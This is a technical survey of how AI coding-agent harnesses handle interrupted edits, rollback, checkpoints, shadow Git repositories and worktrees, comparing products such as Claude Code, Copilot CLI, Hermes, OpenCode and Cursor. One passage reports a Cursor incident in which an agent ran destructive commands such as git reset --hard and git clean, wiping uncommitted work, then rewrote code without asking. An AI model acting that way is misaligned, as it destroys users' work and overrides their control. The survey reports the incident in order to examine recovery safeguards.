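Shi's code index, Codetrip, keeps a journal on disk, and Shi tested it by killing the program. The index stores the source text, the names defined in it and a graph of which functions call which. After an edit, Codetrip saves the complete update in the journal, then updates the names, the source text, its own status record and the graph, in that order. Updating the graph makes the new version official, and Codetrip then clears the journal. Queries wait until all of this is complete.

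In each trial, Shi started Codetrip on one of two open-source Go projects, Gin or Cobra, and made an edit that renamed a function and updated its caller. The test program paused Codetrip either after it saved the journal or after one of the four updates that follow, the last of which comes just before Codetrip clears the journal. The test program then killed Codetrip with SIGKILL, restarted it and compared its answer with that of an index built from scratch.

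Codetrip recovered the complete new version in all 300 trials, 30 for each combination of point and project. The median time from restart to a correct answer ranged from 77 to 131 milliseconds, depending on the project and the point. Shi excluded one further trial, in which Codetrip recovered but the disk was too full to build the comparison index.

The experiment protected the index but not the agent's edits. The test program wrote and flushed the whole edit before each kill, so the source files were never half-changed. If a halt had come between renaming the function and updating its caller, Codetrip would have correctly indexed a half-finished change.

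It is still good evidence that a journal can work in an agent's tools. Codetrip always finishes an interrupted update rather than undoing it, which is possible because the journal contains the entire update. It completes this recovery before accepting any query. A patch tool could do both. However, the 300 trials cover only one edit, repeated at ten combinations of project and stopping point. Shi also notes that they don't cover power failures or writes that stop partway.

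### Treating each command as a transaction

Patch tools don't control shell commands, such as the `sed` command that changed `worker.py`. A harness can't check a command's edits in advance either, because it has no list of the files the command will change. The harness can instead save the files before running the command and restore them if the command fails.

Yan (2025) described an early design of this kind in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*. Rules sort each command into one of three groups. Harmless commands such as `ls` and `git status` run immediately, and the harness blocks plainly destructive ones such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the machine. Before any other command, including `sed -i` and `pip install`, the harness copies the project folder. It then runs the command and checks the exit status, which is conventionally zero for success. If it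 is zero, the harness deletes the copy. Otherwise it restores the folder from the copy and tells the agent about the rollback.

Yan made 20 attempts each with harmless commands, destructive commands, commands that failed and commands that changed files successfully. The harness responded as intended in all 80. The results are encouraging for a prototype, but the test suite had only ten scenarios, and a list of forbidden commands can't cover every script that deletes files.

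In a project of about 250 megabytes, the copying increased the time to install a Python package from 4.69 seconds to 6.51 seconds. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but the extra 1.82 seconds is about 39% of the original time. The delay depends on the size of the project and not on how long the command takes, so a percentage is a poor guide. Over fifty such commands, the delay would add about a minute and a half to a task. At the same copying speed, a five-gigabyte project would add 36 seconds to each command, so larger projects need a filesystem that can take snapshots without copying everything.

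The procedure also has no step for restarting after the harness itself dies. The copy might still be on the disk, but nothing would use it to restore the files. If a user interrupts only the command, the harness keeps running and would undo the command's changes, because a killed command normally produces a nonzero exit status.

### Why an exit status is a poor guide

Yan's rule treats a command with a nonzero exit status as having done something worth undoing. This is reasonable for a package installation that stops halfway, but it works badly for tests, which programmers run to find out what fails.

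Suppose the agent edits `worker.py` with `sed` and runs the tests in the same command, joined by `&&`. The edit is correct, but the tests fail because `test_billing.py` still calls `charge()` without a currency. The command's exit status is nonzero, so the harness restores the old `worker.py`. In Yan's algorithm, the agent receives an error message in place of the command's output, so it might not learn which tests failed and could repeat the same edit, which the harness would undo again.

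Running the tests separately would preserve the edit, but it would still trigger a needless restore of the whole folder. That could erase coverage reports and pytest's list of failed tests, which the agent may want for its next step. Other commands also exit with a nonzero status for ordinary results, such as `diff`, which exits with 1 when two files differ.

A zero exit status, which normally indicates success, is no more reliable. `sed` normally exits with zero even if its pattern matches nothing and the file stays unchanged. In `pytest | tail`, which shows only the end of the test output, the shell by default reports the status of `tail`, so a failed test run counts as a success. A command that correctly edits one file also returns zero, even if the task still requires changes to other files.

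A harness could instead keep the copy after a nonzero status, show the agent the output and a list of changed files, and let the agent or the user decide whether to restore. This gives up the automatic guarantee, but that guarantee depends on the nonzero status, which often means something else. Automatic rollback still makes sense for a few kinds of command whose failures are easy to interpret, such as package installations.

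### When a user edits the same file

Atomic writes do not prevent the user and the agent from overwriting each other's work. Suppose the agent reads `api.py` and spends 20 seconds composing a new version, and the user adds a line to the file and saves it during that time. The agent then replaces the file with its own version, and the user's line disappears even though both writes were atomic and succeeded. Programmers call this a lost update.

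The user can also overwrite the agent's work by having the file open in an editor while the agent changes it and then saving the older text, unless the editor detects the change on disk and warns the user.

Patch tools reduce the risk of overwriting a user's edits because they read the file again just before they change it. If the user has added a line below the agent's hunk, claudette keeps both changes. If the new line is above the hunk, the patch normally fails, because claudette looks for the hunk only at the line number given in the patch. The patch also fails if the user has changed the lines that the hunk has to match. After a failure, the agent has to read the file again. modulex offers a stricter check, in which the caller supplies each file's exact expected contents. If any file differs, even in an unrelated line, the package rejects the whole batch before it writes anything. A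 save in the very short gap between the check and the rename would still be lost.

Rollback leaves a much longer gap between copying files and overwriting them. In Yan's design, the harness copies the whole project before a command and may restore it afterwards. If the user edits a file during a five-minute test run and the tests fail, the restore would erase that edit along with anything the command changed. modulex has a similar weakness when a caller undoes an earlier successful batch, because its rollback function overwrites the files without checking whether anyone has edited them since. A harness that restores files while a user is working should apply the same checks to a restore as to an edit, and should leave alone any file the command did not change.

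Some collaborative editors instead merge small insertions and deletions from everyone working on a document, which can include an agent. This keeps everyone's edits, but the merged code may not work. If the user renames a variable while the agent adds a line that uses the old name, both edits are kept and the program fails.

### Atomic steps in an unfinished task

Grouping edits reduces the number of half-finished states. If the agent had changed `billing.py`, `api.py` and `0007.sql` in one atomic patch, the six-file change would have had three partial states instead of five. A single patch for all six files would have had no partial states among the files.

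An agent usually can't make a whole change in one step, because it has to put some of its code on disk to compile and test it, and the results determine what it writes next. It could develop the change in a separate copy of the code and apply one patch at the end, but then the half-finished work would be in that copy. A database migration would also remain a separate step, since a patch can create a migration file such as `0007.sql` but can't run it against the database.

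In the payment example, the agent was halted between edits, so a patch tool would have had no open journal to recover from, and a harness that treated commands as transactions would have had no failed edit to undo. But `reports.py` and `test_billing.py` would still be unchanged. To return to the state before the task began, the harness would need a checkpoint taken before the first edit and kept through all the successful steps that followed.

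## Checkpoints of the agent's working directory

Coding agents save such checkpoints in two main ways. Some harnesses copy each file just before their own edit tools change it. Others record all the project's files together in a shadow repository, a second Git repository that the harness keeps separate from the project's own history. File copies use fewer resources, but they generally miss changes made by shell commands.

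### Copying each file before an edit

Claude Code uses file copies for its checkpoints. According to Anthropic, it copies a file before changing it with any of its three edit tools (Write, Edit and NotebookEdit), and each prompt that starts a turn counts as a checkpoint. If the user runs `/rewind` and picks a prompt, Claude Code restores the modified files to their content at that point and deletes the files it has created since.

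The harness copies only the files it is about to change, so a checkpoint uses about the same resources in a huge project as in a small one. The copies don't depend on Git's ignore rules. Many projects keep passwords and settings in an ignored file called `.env`. Anthropic does not list ignored files among its exclusions, so a rewind should restore `.env` if an edit tool changed it. Several shadow repositories leave that file out.

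The main changes that checkpoints miss are those made by shell commands. When the agent runs `sed -i`, the harness doesn't copy the file first, so it has nothing to restore. If an edit tool changed the same file earlier in the main conversation, the harness has a copy from before that edit, and rewinding to it also removes the `sed` change. If `sed` ran before the edit tool, the copy already includes the `sed` change, so rewinding to it leaves that change in place.

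Anthropic also warns that rewinding usually doesn't undo edits by sub-agents, even though they use the same edit tools, and recommends using Git to undo them. Sub-agents are common enough for this to affect many users. Rewinding skips symbolic links and hard links (two names for one stored file). Before version 2.1.216, it followed these links when writing and deleting, which could change files elsewhere on the computer.

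Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, changed to a similar design. On 7 August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that the agent's `/rewind` command no longer needed Git and would preserve edits made after Copilot's own. Previously, according to an older GitHub guide, the harness took a snapshot of the whole workspace at each prompt. Rewinding also reverted shell changes and the user's manual edits, and deleted every file created since the snapshot. GitHub's current guide still includes the old warning about this, although the rest of the page describes rewind as restoring only the files Copilot changed. The guide doesn't specify whether these include files changed by shell commands.

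### How a shadow repository takes a snapshot

Cline, Gemini CLI, Kilo Code, OpenCode, Docker Agent, Hermes Agent and the command-line version of Kiro use shadow repositories, which rely on the way Git separates a project's records from its files. The records are in the Git directory, normally a hidden folder called `.git` inside the project. However, two settings, `GIT_DIR` and `GIT_WORK_TREE`, can pair any Git directory with any folder of files.

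OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, a walkthrough of the source code of three agents, lists the commands that OpenCode ran in the version it examined. In the payment project, they would work like this:

1. `git init`, run once, creates a second Git directory outside the project. For every later command, the harness sets `GIT_DIR` to this directory and `GIT_WORK_TREE` to the payment project.
2. `git add .` stores the contents of new and changed files in the shadow repository and updates its index. Git files each set of contents under a hash, a name calculated from the contents themselves, so a file that has not changed takes up no extra space.
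3. `git write-tree` turns the index into a tree, an object that lists every file with the hash of its contents. It prints the tree's own hash, 40 characters that identify the whole snapshot.
4. The harness saves that hash so that it can find the snapshot again.

The index in step 2 belongs to the shadow repository, so taking a snapshot doesn't change what the user has staged in the project. Neither `git status` nor `git log` shows the snapshot there.

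Harnesses differ in how they save a snapshot's hash. Kilo Code's *Checkpoints* explains that Kilo stores it next to the conversation. Every hour, Kilo runs Git's cleanup command, which deletes objects more than seven days old that no branch or other reference leads to. An older snapshot can therefore disappear while a session still lists its hash. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, Hermes wraps each snapshot's tree in a commit and points a reference at it, so Git keeps the snapshot until Hermes drops it.

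A shadow repository also misses some files. `git add` skips files that match the project's `.gitignore`, which normally include build products, installed packages and `.env`. A project can list more ignored files in `.git/info/exclude`. A second Git directory would not pick up that list by itself, and Docker's *Snapshots* describes copying the rules into it. Some harnesses add size limits so that a large dataset or log doesn't fill the disk. If the project contains another Git repository, Hermes may store only a pointer to that repository's last commit. It then blocks a full rollback because it has no copy of the uncommitted work in that repository.

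Like a journal on disk, snapshots contain complete copies of source files, so OpenCode's *Snapshots* advises users to treat the data folder as sensitive.

### Restoring a snapshot

A full restore has to revert changed files, bring back deleted ones and remove any that the agent has created since the snapshot. `git checkout`, given a tree hash and a filename, does the first two. It can't remove a new file such as `0007.sql`, because the old tree has no entry for it. In the version of OpenCode that OpenOxide examined, the harness tried to check out each affected file. If that failed, it ran `git ls-tree` to see whether the snapshot contained the file, and deleted the file if not.

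Deleting every file that is missing from a snapshot would be dangerous, because ignored files and files above the size limit are missing from every snapshot, even if the user created them months ago. Kilo and OpenCode avoid this by comparing the snapshots from before and after each step and recording which files changed. A rollback then restores or deletes only those files. The comparison also finds files that shell commands changed, but it doesn't show who changed them. If the user saved a new line in `reports.py` while a step was running, the harness would attribute the change to the agent, and a rollback would remove the line.

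Kiro's command-line agent deletes less by default. According to Kiro's *Checkpointing*, an ordinary restore reverts changed files and brings back deleted ones, but it keeps new files unless the user adds `--hard`. In the payment example, an ordinary restore would bring back the old code but leave `0007.sql` in the project.

A restore also changes several files, so it too can fail halfway. Command Code, another agent, first checks that every backup exists and is readable, and it aborts the whole operation if it can't restore one of the files. Kilo, OpenCode and Hermes save the current state before they roll back, so the user can undo the rollback.

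Kilo, OpenCode and Copilot CLI also refuse to roll back while the agent is working. This restriction may not stop background processes left over from a cancelled command.

### Both designs in the payment example

Suppose the agent changed `worker.py` with `sed` and made all its other changes with the edit tool. The user then returns to a checkpoint from just before the agent's first edit.

| Item | Claude Code's file copies | A full restore from a shadow repository |
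|---|---|---|
| `billing.py` | restored | restored |
| `api.py` | restored, with the user's line | restored, with the user's line |
| `0007.sql` | removed | removed |
| `worker.py` | still changed | restored |
| `reports.py`, `test_billing.py` | never changed | never changed |
| development database | still has the new column | still has the new column |

After the rewind in Claude Code, `worker.py` still passes a currency to `charge()`, but the restored `charge()` doesn't accept one. Payments from the background process will fail once it loads the new file. The user may not expect this after restoring the code. `git status` would list `worker.py` as modified, along with `api.py`, which still has the user's line. The user could then run `git restore worker.py`, which is safe here because that file had no uncommitted changes when the task began.

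Removing `0007.sql` also removes the file that would have explained the extra column in the database.

### Commits in the project's own repository

A harness can also use the project's own Git history for checkpoints. The best-known example is Aider, an agent that runs in the terminal. According to Aider's *Git integration*, it commits its changes every time it edits a file. If the file already has uncommitted changes, Aider commits those separately first. In the payment example, the user's line in `api.py` would have its own commit, so `git blame` could distinguish it from the agent's lines.

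These commits don't expire, and every Git tool can read them. But they fill the history with small steps, and Aider commits the user's unfinished line without being asked. By default, Aider also skips pre-commit hooks, the checks that many projects run before accepting a commit. Users can turn off either kind of automatic commit.

Aider's `/undo` command reverses Aider's last commit. In the version that OpenOxide examined, it does not work if Aider did not make the most recent commit, if the user has already pushed that commit to a server, or if any file in the commit has changed since. It also does not work if the commit created a new file. `/undo` therefore could not reverse a commit that added `0007.sql`, though the user still could with ordinary Git commands.

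Codex used to make hidden commits, called ghost commits in *feat: git tooling for undo*, the change that introduced them. Codex wrote each one into the project's own repository with `git commit-tree` but attached no branch or tag, so the visible history stayed the same. To undo a turn, it ran `git restore` with the ghost commit as the source. According to OpenOxide, Codex also recorded which untracked files existed before the turn, so that it could delete the agent's new files and leave the user's alone.

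Codex no longer works this way. *chore: un-ship undo* turned the feature off by default and disabled its menu command. OpenAI removed the hidden commits on 27 April 2026, according to *Commit Graph* (2026), a mirror of the project's change log. The undo operation now only reports that it is unavailable, and the log entry gives no reason for the change. OpenAI's *Codex app features* describes a pane in the desktop app where users can revert single blocks of changes or whole files, and an option to run the agent in a separate worktree. Some users want the old command back, and one participant in */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, has built a replacement that saves snapshots with Git.

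*How Entire Works Under the Hood* (Danjou) describes Entire, an add-on for Claude Code and Gemini CLI that saves checkpoints in the project's own repository, on local branches that the user never checks out. Entire finds the files to save by searching the conversation log for edit-tool calls, so it would probably miss `worker.py`. But each time the user sends a prompt, before the agent can edit anything, Entire also records what has changed since the last checkpoint. This helps separate the user's work from the agent's.

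### Current products compared

| Product | When it saves | What it covers | What it skips | How long it keeps checkpoints | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | at each prompt | files its edit tools change | shell changes, most sub-agent edits, links | the last 100 per session, for about 30 days | yes, but not in its developer kit |
| Copilot CLI | at each prompt | files Copilot changes | files over 10 MB, turns that change over 500 files | no limit stated | yes |
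| Cline | after each tool call | all project files | nothing stated | across editor sessions | yes |
| Gemini CLI | before each approved call to a file-changing tool | all project files | nothing stated | no limit stated | no |
| Kilo Code | before and after each model step | project files | ignored files | at least 7 days | yes |
| OpenCode | before and after each model step | files in the active folder | ignored files, untracked files over 2 MiB | no limit stated | yes |
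| Kiro CLI | at each turn and tool call | files modified in the session | files outside the working folder | until the session ends | no |
| Hermes Agent | before the first edit or listed shell command in a turn | project files | files over 10 MB, folders with over 50,000 files, installed packages | up to 20 per project, until 7 days without use | no |
| Docker Agent | at the start and end of each turn | files in the working folder | ignored files, new files over 2 MiB | until Git's cleanup removes them | no |
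| Aider | after each edit | files Aider edits | other files | permanently | yes |

Kiro last updated its page in November 2025. Its editor works differently from its command-line agent. Vogel and Kiuna explain in *Never lose your way* that the editor's checkpoints are automatic and cover only the files the agent modified in the current session.

A checkpoint can help after an unexpected halt only if the harness was already saving them, so the last column is one of the most important. Four of the ten harnesses leave checkpoints off by default. Nous Research says it turned them off in Hermes because most users never roll back and the snapshots take up considerable space over time. Cline leaves them on but suggests, in *Checkpoints*, disabling them in very large repositories, where a commit after every tool call can slow the agent down.

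The products that keep checkpoints for only a session or a week are meant for undoing recent mistakes. Someone who discovers after a month that an agent damaged `reports.py` will normally need to restore it from a commit or a backup.

### Edits the user makes after the checkpoint

Products differ in what a rollback does to repairs the user has made by hand since the agent stopped. Vogel and Kiuna warn that Kiro's editor restores the whole of every file the agent touched, which removes any lines the user added afterwards. Codex's undo did the same, and this was the intended behaviour according to its test suite.

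Copilot CLI and Hermes instead compare each file with what the agent last wrote. If the contents differ, they treat the file as edited by someone else, leave it alone and notify the user. This protects the user's work, but the rollback may be incomplete. Suppose the user corrects a spelling mistake in `billing.py` after the agent stops and then rolls back. The harness would restore `api.py` but leave the agent's changes in `billing.py`, so the two files might no longer work together.

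Hermes also wrongly counts some of the agent's changes as the user's, because it records only what its two edit tools wrote. In the payment example, the checkpoint saved before the first edit contains the old `worker.py`, but a plain `/rollback` skips the file because no edit tool wrote to it. Likewise, if the agent edits `billing.py` and then runs a formatter on it, Hermes treats the formatted file as the user's work. Adding `--all` restores these files but also overwrites all the user's changes.

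If the agent often changes files with shell commands, users should therefore check the list of skipped files after every rollback. Hermes can also show how the current files differ from a checkpoint before it restores anything.

### How the trigger affects what a halt costs

When an agent is interrupted, the edits it has finished normally remain in the working directory. If the user then wants to undo one bad change, and the nearest earlier checkpoint also predates several good ones, restoring that checkpoint removes the good changes too.

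In the payment example, suppose the `sed` pattern also matched a line in `worker.py` that it shouldn't have. The three earlier edits were correct, so the user wants to return to the state just before that command ran.

| Product | Nearest checkpoint before `sed` | Good edits that a full restore removes |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | after the agent created `0007.sql` | none |
| Gemini CLI | before the agent created `0007.sql` | `0007.sql` |
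| Hermes Agent | before the agent edited `billing.py` | all three |
| Claude Code | at the user's prompt | all three, while the `sed` change remains |

The row for Gemini CLI assumes that shell commands don't trigger checkpoints, because Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing* gives only edit tools as examples of tools that do. Each checkpoint contains all the project's files, so it still covers changes that shell commands make to them.

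Hermes takes at most one checkpoint per folder in each turn, but it can restore a single file from that checkpoint. In this example, restoring only `worker.py` would fix the problem without removing anything else. This works whenever the file with the bad change has no good changes in it. If the agent had made ten correct edits to `worker.py` before the bad one, the user would need a more recent checkpoint to keep those edits.

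Kilo takes snapshots before and after every model step, but its interface lets users return only to the point just before one of their messages. The intermediate snapshots help Kilo identify changed files, and users can't restore them. This hardly matters for most turns, which are short, but returning to the last message after a very long turn could undo nearly an hour of work.

Another weakness of Hermes's trigger is that it looks for particular shell commands, such as `rm`, `mv` and `sed -i`, and for output redirected into a file. If a turn begins with a Python script that rewrites six files, Hermes may not take a checkpoint first. The checkpoint before the next edit would then already contain the script's changes.

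Some products save a snapshot after each step as well as before it, but an interruption may prevent the second snapshot. OpenCode's earlier guide, *Undo*, warned that interrupted steps got no closing snapshot, so their changes could remain after an undo. The current guide says that OpenCode takes a snapshot when a step succeeds or fails, but still warns that interrupted work can leave changes behind if either the opening or closing snapshot is missing.

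In the payment example, OpenCode would normally have complete pairs of snapshots for all four changed files, because the halt came during the tests, after the changes were made. If the agent had instead run `sed` and the tests in one command, and the computer had crashed before the command finished, that step would have no second snapshot. OpenCode would have no record that the step changed `worker.py`, and an undo would probably leave that change in place. But the first snapshot would still contain the old contents, so a harness could find the change when it restarts by comparing that snapshot with the files on disk.

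A snapshot taken before a change is more important for recovering from a halt than one taken after it. The later snapshot is mainly useful for working out which files the agent changed and for returning to the middle of a turn.

### Checkpoints that contain inconsistent code

More frequent checkpoints also save more half-finished states. A harness that saves after every tool call would save the payment project after the edit to `billing.py` and again after the edit to `api.py`. If the currency argument is required, neither snapshot contains a working program, so a user who restores either one still has a half-finished change.

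SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility*, a guide to working with coding agents, gives the example of an agent that renames a function, then updates its 12 callers, the tests and the documentation before a bug appears. If the user rolls back to just after the renaming, all 12 callers still use the old name. Later edits often depend on earlier ones, so without checkpoints that contain consistent code, the start of the session may be the only safe place to return to.

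Checkpoint labels don't help much because they don't show whether the program worked when the checkpoint was made. Gemini CLI names a checkpoint after the time, the file and the tool, and Hermes lists the time, the command and the number of changed lines. A user can find the checkpoint made before `sed` ran from these details, but not whether the code worked at that point. A harness could add the most recent test result, although tests can fail for harmless reasons when they run partway through a change.

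SE-ML recommends running the tests before the agent starts, then committing after each coherent unit of work that passes its checks. If the new argument to `charge()` is required, most of the files have to change together, which leaves few such units. The agent could create more by making the argument optional, with dollars as the default. It would first apply the migration and change `billing.py`, then update `reports.py` to keep currencies separate, and only then let `api.py` and `worker.py` pass currencies other than dollars. Existing calls would keep working throughout, so the agent could test and commit after each stage, and an interruption between stages would leave a usable program.

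## Working in a separate copy of the repository

Checkpoints let a user undo changes an agent has already made to the project's files. Alternatively, the agent can work in a separate copy of the repository until its change is complete. If it halts partway, the half-finished change stays in the copy and the user's own files are unaffected.

### Where the agent can work

A Git branch is a name that points to a commit and moves forward with each new commit. Giving the agent its own branch keeps its commits apart from the main branch, but the agent still edits the folder the user works in, so if it stops partway, those files stay half-changed. The user's uncommitted line in `api.py` also stays there after the switch to the new branch, and the agent may commit it with its own work.

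A worktree is a second folder attached to the same repository, while a clone is an independent repository with its own folder. A cloud sandbox usually holds a clone on another company's computer.

| Where the agent works | User's files after a halt | Git records it shares with the user | Databases and servers on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| new branch, same folder | half-changed | all | within reach |
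| worktree | unchanged | history, branches, stash, settings | within reach |
| local clone | unchanged | at most the stored history | within reach |
| cloud sandbox | unchanged | none | normally out of reach |

A local clone takes less space than a full copy because Git by default hard-links the stored history where it can. It suits an agent that runs risky Git commands, since deleting a branch in the clone doesn't delete it in the user's repository. The user has to fetch the agent's commits from the clone before merging them.

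OpenAI's *Codex Manual* tells users to push their code to GitHub before they start a cloud session, because the sandbox clones it from there. A task delegated from a local editor also includes the user's uncommitted work. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent has no internet access in the cloud by default, so it could not have migrated a database on the user's computer.

### A worktree from creation to removal

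The command `git worktree add ../currency` creates a folder called `currency` and a branch of the same name, starting from the current commit. According to Git's manual, each worktree has its own files, index and HEAD (the pointer to the commit the worktree is based on). It also has its own record of an unfinished merge, so an agent can be in the middle of a merge without affecting the user's folder.

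All worktrees share the commits, the branches and, by default, the settings, so the user can inspect the agent's commits from the main folder as soon as the agent makes them. Worktrees also share the stash, the list where `git stash` sets uncommitted changes aside. If the user stashes the line in `api.py` and the agent later runs `git stash pop` in its worktree, Git may apply the user's line there and remove it from the list.

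Git normally lets only one worktree use a branch at a time. The Codex app avoids this limit by using a "detached HEAD", which points directly to a commit instead of a branch.

The agent edits and tests in the worktree, and someone then merges its branch. `git worktree remove` deletes the folder afterwards, but if the folder contains modified or untracked files, the command fails unless the user adds `--force`, which discards those uncommitted changes. The branch and its commits remain. If the agent committed on a detached HEAD, no branch leads to those commits, and Git's garbage collection may eventually delete them after the folder is removed.

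### Publishing with one reference update

Git stores a commit before any branch points to it. An agent can therefore prepare all six files of the `charge()` change in advance, then publish them in one step by pointing `main` to the new commit. The harness can do this with `git update-ref`, supplying the new commit and the one it expects `main` to point to. Git then updates `main` only if it still points to the expected commit.

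Suppose `main` points to commit A when the agent starts, and the agent builds commit B on it. If a colleague moves `main` to commit C first, the update from A to B fails and `main` stays at C, so the colleague's work isn't lost. The agent then has to combine its work with C, run the tests again and retry with C as the expected value. If the agent is interrupted, `main` still points to either the old commit or the new one.

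Git can also move several branches in one transaction, so either all of them move or none do. However, a program that reads the branches during the transaction may see only some of them moved.

Moving a branch this way does not change any files on disk. If the user's folder has `main` checked out, it still contains the old code, and `git status` shows the difference as staged changes that reverse the agent's work. Committing those changes would undo the whole task. People therefore normally use `git merge` to update a branch they have checked out, since it writes the changed files and then moves the branch.

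The merge again writes each file separately, so SIGKILL could stop it after three of the six. Git has complete copies of both versions, though, so the user can restore the affected files from either one. A website that runs directly from a folder can avoid even this brief mix of old and new files if its operator puts the new version in a separate folder and then switches a symbolic link to it with one rename.

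### A merge or rebase that stops partway

If `main` has not moved since the agent started, a merge just advances `main` to the agent's commit, which Git calls a fast-forward. Otherwise Git has to combine two sets of changes, and it stops if both sides changed the same lines.

Suppose the agent has finished all six files, but the user has meanwhile committed the line in `api.py` to `main`, and the agent changed the same block. Running `git merge` then stops with a conflict. According to Git's manual, HEAD still points to the user's last commit, but the five files without conflicts are already updated in the user's folder and index. In `api.py`, marker lines surround the two versions of the block. The index keeps the user's version of the file, the agent's version and their common ancestor, and a reference called `MERGE_HEAD` points to the agent's commit.

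The user's folder is half-changed again, though Git has a record of the unfinished merge. Once someone has resolved the conflict, `git merge --continue` completes the merge, while `git merge --abort` tries to restore the files to their state before the merge. `git merge --quit` is riskier after an interruption because it discards the record of the merge but leaves the files as they are, which can make it hard to tell that the merge was never finished.

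A rebase replays a branch's commits one at a time on top of a newer commit. If the fourth of six commits causes a conflict, Git has already replayed three. Git offers `--continue` and `--abort` here too, and `--abort` returns to the original branch. A third option, `--skip`, leaves out the commit that caused the conflict, so an agent that uses it to get past an error may drop part of its own change.

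It is safer for the agent to merge `main` into its own branch, inside the worktree. Any conflicts then occur in the copy, and the agent can test the combined code before completing the merge, as Willison suggests. If `main` has no new commits by then, it can be fast-forwarded to the agent's branch. An interruption during the merge or testing doesn't change the user's files.

### Several sub-agents in one folder

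A Cursor user lost uncommitted work in 2026 when several sub-agents edited the same folder at the same time and overwrote each other's changes. *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* (Prejsnar, 2026) reports that the main agent had divided a large restructuring of a Java desktop program among the sub-agents, although the program already had many uncommitted changes.

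The agent made this worse when it tried to recover. It reportedly used commands such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes to tracked files, and `git clean`, which deletes untracked files. These commands wiped out earlier work, including policy files that nobody had committed. The agent then began rewriting the lost code without asking the user how to proceed.

In its reply, Cursor attributed the loss to sub-agents sharing one folder without coordination of who could write where, and to a setting called Auto-Run that allowed destructive commands without approval. It suggested trying the editor's own file history to recover the lost work. This is a single report, but Cursor said it had seen the problem before.

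Cursor recommended using a separate worktree for each task and committing before any large run. Separate worktrees would have stopped the sub-agents from overwriting each other's files, and a `git reset --hard` in one would not have touched the user's folder. Committing first would still have been necessary, because a new worktree normally contains only committed files and the restructuring may have depended on the user's uncommitted ones.

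Two sub-agents that rewrite the same function in separate worktrees will still produce a merge conflict later. This is still an improvement, because Git reports the conflict and keeps both versions as long as the sub-agents have committed their work. OpenAI's manual advises against having two sessions modify the same files at all.

### How often to commit

OpenAI's documentation recommends frequent commits so that users can roll back in small steps. An agent that commits after every edit loses little work if it is interrupted or a destructive command runs, and its commit messages can record what remains to be done.

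However, as with frequent checkpoints, many of these commits contain code that doesn't work. This can mislead `git bisect`, which looks for the commit that introduced a bug by testing versions between a good one and a bad one. If the currency argument is required and the agent commits each file separately, several versions in a row will fail for reasons unrelated to the bug, and the search may identify the wrong commit.

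Committing only when the tests pass avoids this, but it can leave a lot of work unprotected. If the payment tests pass only after the last edit, an agent interrupted before then leaves no commit.

An agent with its own branch can commit often while it works, then combine those commits into one or a few that pass the tests before anyone merges them. This keeps most of the benefits of both frequent commits and a history of working versions. Willison thinks a project's authors may edit its history, and finds that agents are good at combining commits. Frequent commits therefore seem the better default on an agent's private branch, but a branch that other people build on should receive only working versions.

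### Which products create worktrees

Claude Code, the Codex app and Cursor can all create worktrees, but none of them automatically puts every ordinary session in one.

| Product | When it uses a worktree | What the copy starts from | Which old copies it deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | on request, and by default for background sessions that edit files | the main branch on the server | automatically, only those without unsaved work |
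| Codex app | when the user selects it, and for scheduled tasks | a branch the user chooses, with uncommitted changes if wanted | all but the latest 15, after saving a snapshot |
| Cursor | on request, and for each model in a comparison | not stated | all but the newest 25 on the computer |

The Codex entries describe the app as of March 2026. Codex's command-line version doesn't create worktrees automatically (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Worktree Lifecycle*). In Claude Code, sub-agents share the main session's folder unless the user asks for separate worktrees or configures them.

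In a September 2024 blog post, Cursor described its "shadow workspace", a hidden editor window in which an agent could check its code for errors without disturbing the user. The shadow workspace no longer exists. According to a staff reply in *Is cursor shadow workspace still available?*, worktrees and cloud agents have replaced it as an isolated place for background work.

A worktree is only a folder, so an agent that can write elsewhere on the computer can still change the user's files. Anthropic says that during a worktree session, Claude Code blocks its edit tools and any Git commands it recognises from acting on the main folder. But it doesn't track which files a shell command writes, so `cp` or `>` could still overwrite a file in the main folder. Cursor's worktree commands rely more on the model following instructions. Notes from AI Engineer on a 2026 conference talk describe a prompt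 with emphatic instructions for the model to stay in its assigned folder.

A halted agent also leaves its worktree behind, and these copies accumulate. Each has its own project files, installed packages and build caches. If the packages take up two gigabytes, 15 worktrees need 30 gigabytes for packages alone.

Automatic cleanup saves space but could delete a half-finished change that someone meant to return to. Claude Code's periodic cleanup keeps any worktree with changed files, untracked files or unpushed commits. Cursor's *Worktrees* guide mentions no such exception and warns that worktrees the user created with `git worktree add` can also be deleted. Before deleting a copy by hand, the user should check the folder as well as the branch, because an agent that stops before its first commit leaves an empty branch that can look like finished work.

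### The payment example in a worktree

Suppose the user had started Claude Code in a worktree, and the agent had halted at the same point, during the tests.

| Item | User's folder | Agent's worktree |
|---|---|---|
| `billing.py`, `worker.py` | old | changed |
| `api.py` | old, with the user's line | changed, without the user's line |
| `0007.sql` | absent | untracked |
| `reports.py`, `test_billing.py` | old | old |
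| development database | has the new column | the same database |

The user can keep working and return to the agent's copy later. When the user resumes the session, Claude Code normally goes back to the worktree. If the worktree no longer exists, an interactive session displays a notice and continues in the folder where the user launched Claude Code, which may be the main one.

The user's line is missing from the copy because nobody had committed it. By default, the copy would also lack any commits the user had not pushed to the server. A setting makes Claude Code start from the user's latest local commit instead, but that still leaves out uncommitted edits. When the user merges the agent's branch, Git will not start the merge, because it would change `api.py` while that file contains an uncommitted line. The user has to commit or stash the line first.

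A new worktree also lacks files that Git ignores, such as installed packages and `.env`, although a copy-on-write sandbox can include them. Claude Code can copy the ignored files that the user lists in `.worktreeinclude`. Cursor can run a setup script, and one of its example scripts installs packages, copies `.env` and runs the project's database migrations.

Copying `.env` can give the agent access to the shared database, because the file often contains the database's address. Without that address, the agent's migration might have failed instead of changing the database that the user's folder relies on. `git status` in that folder lists only the user's own line, but the old code now runs against the new table. If the currency column requires a value and has no default, every new payment in the user's local version will fail. A setup script can prevent this by creating a separate database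 for each worktree and writing its address into the copied `.env`.

Network ports cause a similar problem. In *How to work with worktrees?*, a post on Cursor's forum, Ingvar reports that agents in different worktrees always try to use the same development server on port 3000. One agent's tests may then check another agent's copy of the code, as can happen when a test server is left running after a halt. Each worktree therefore needs its own port as well as its own database.

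## Snapshots of the whole filesystem and running processes

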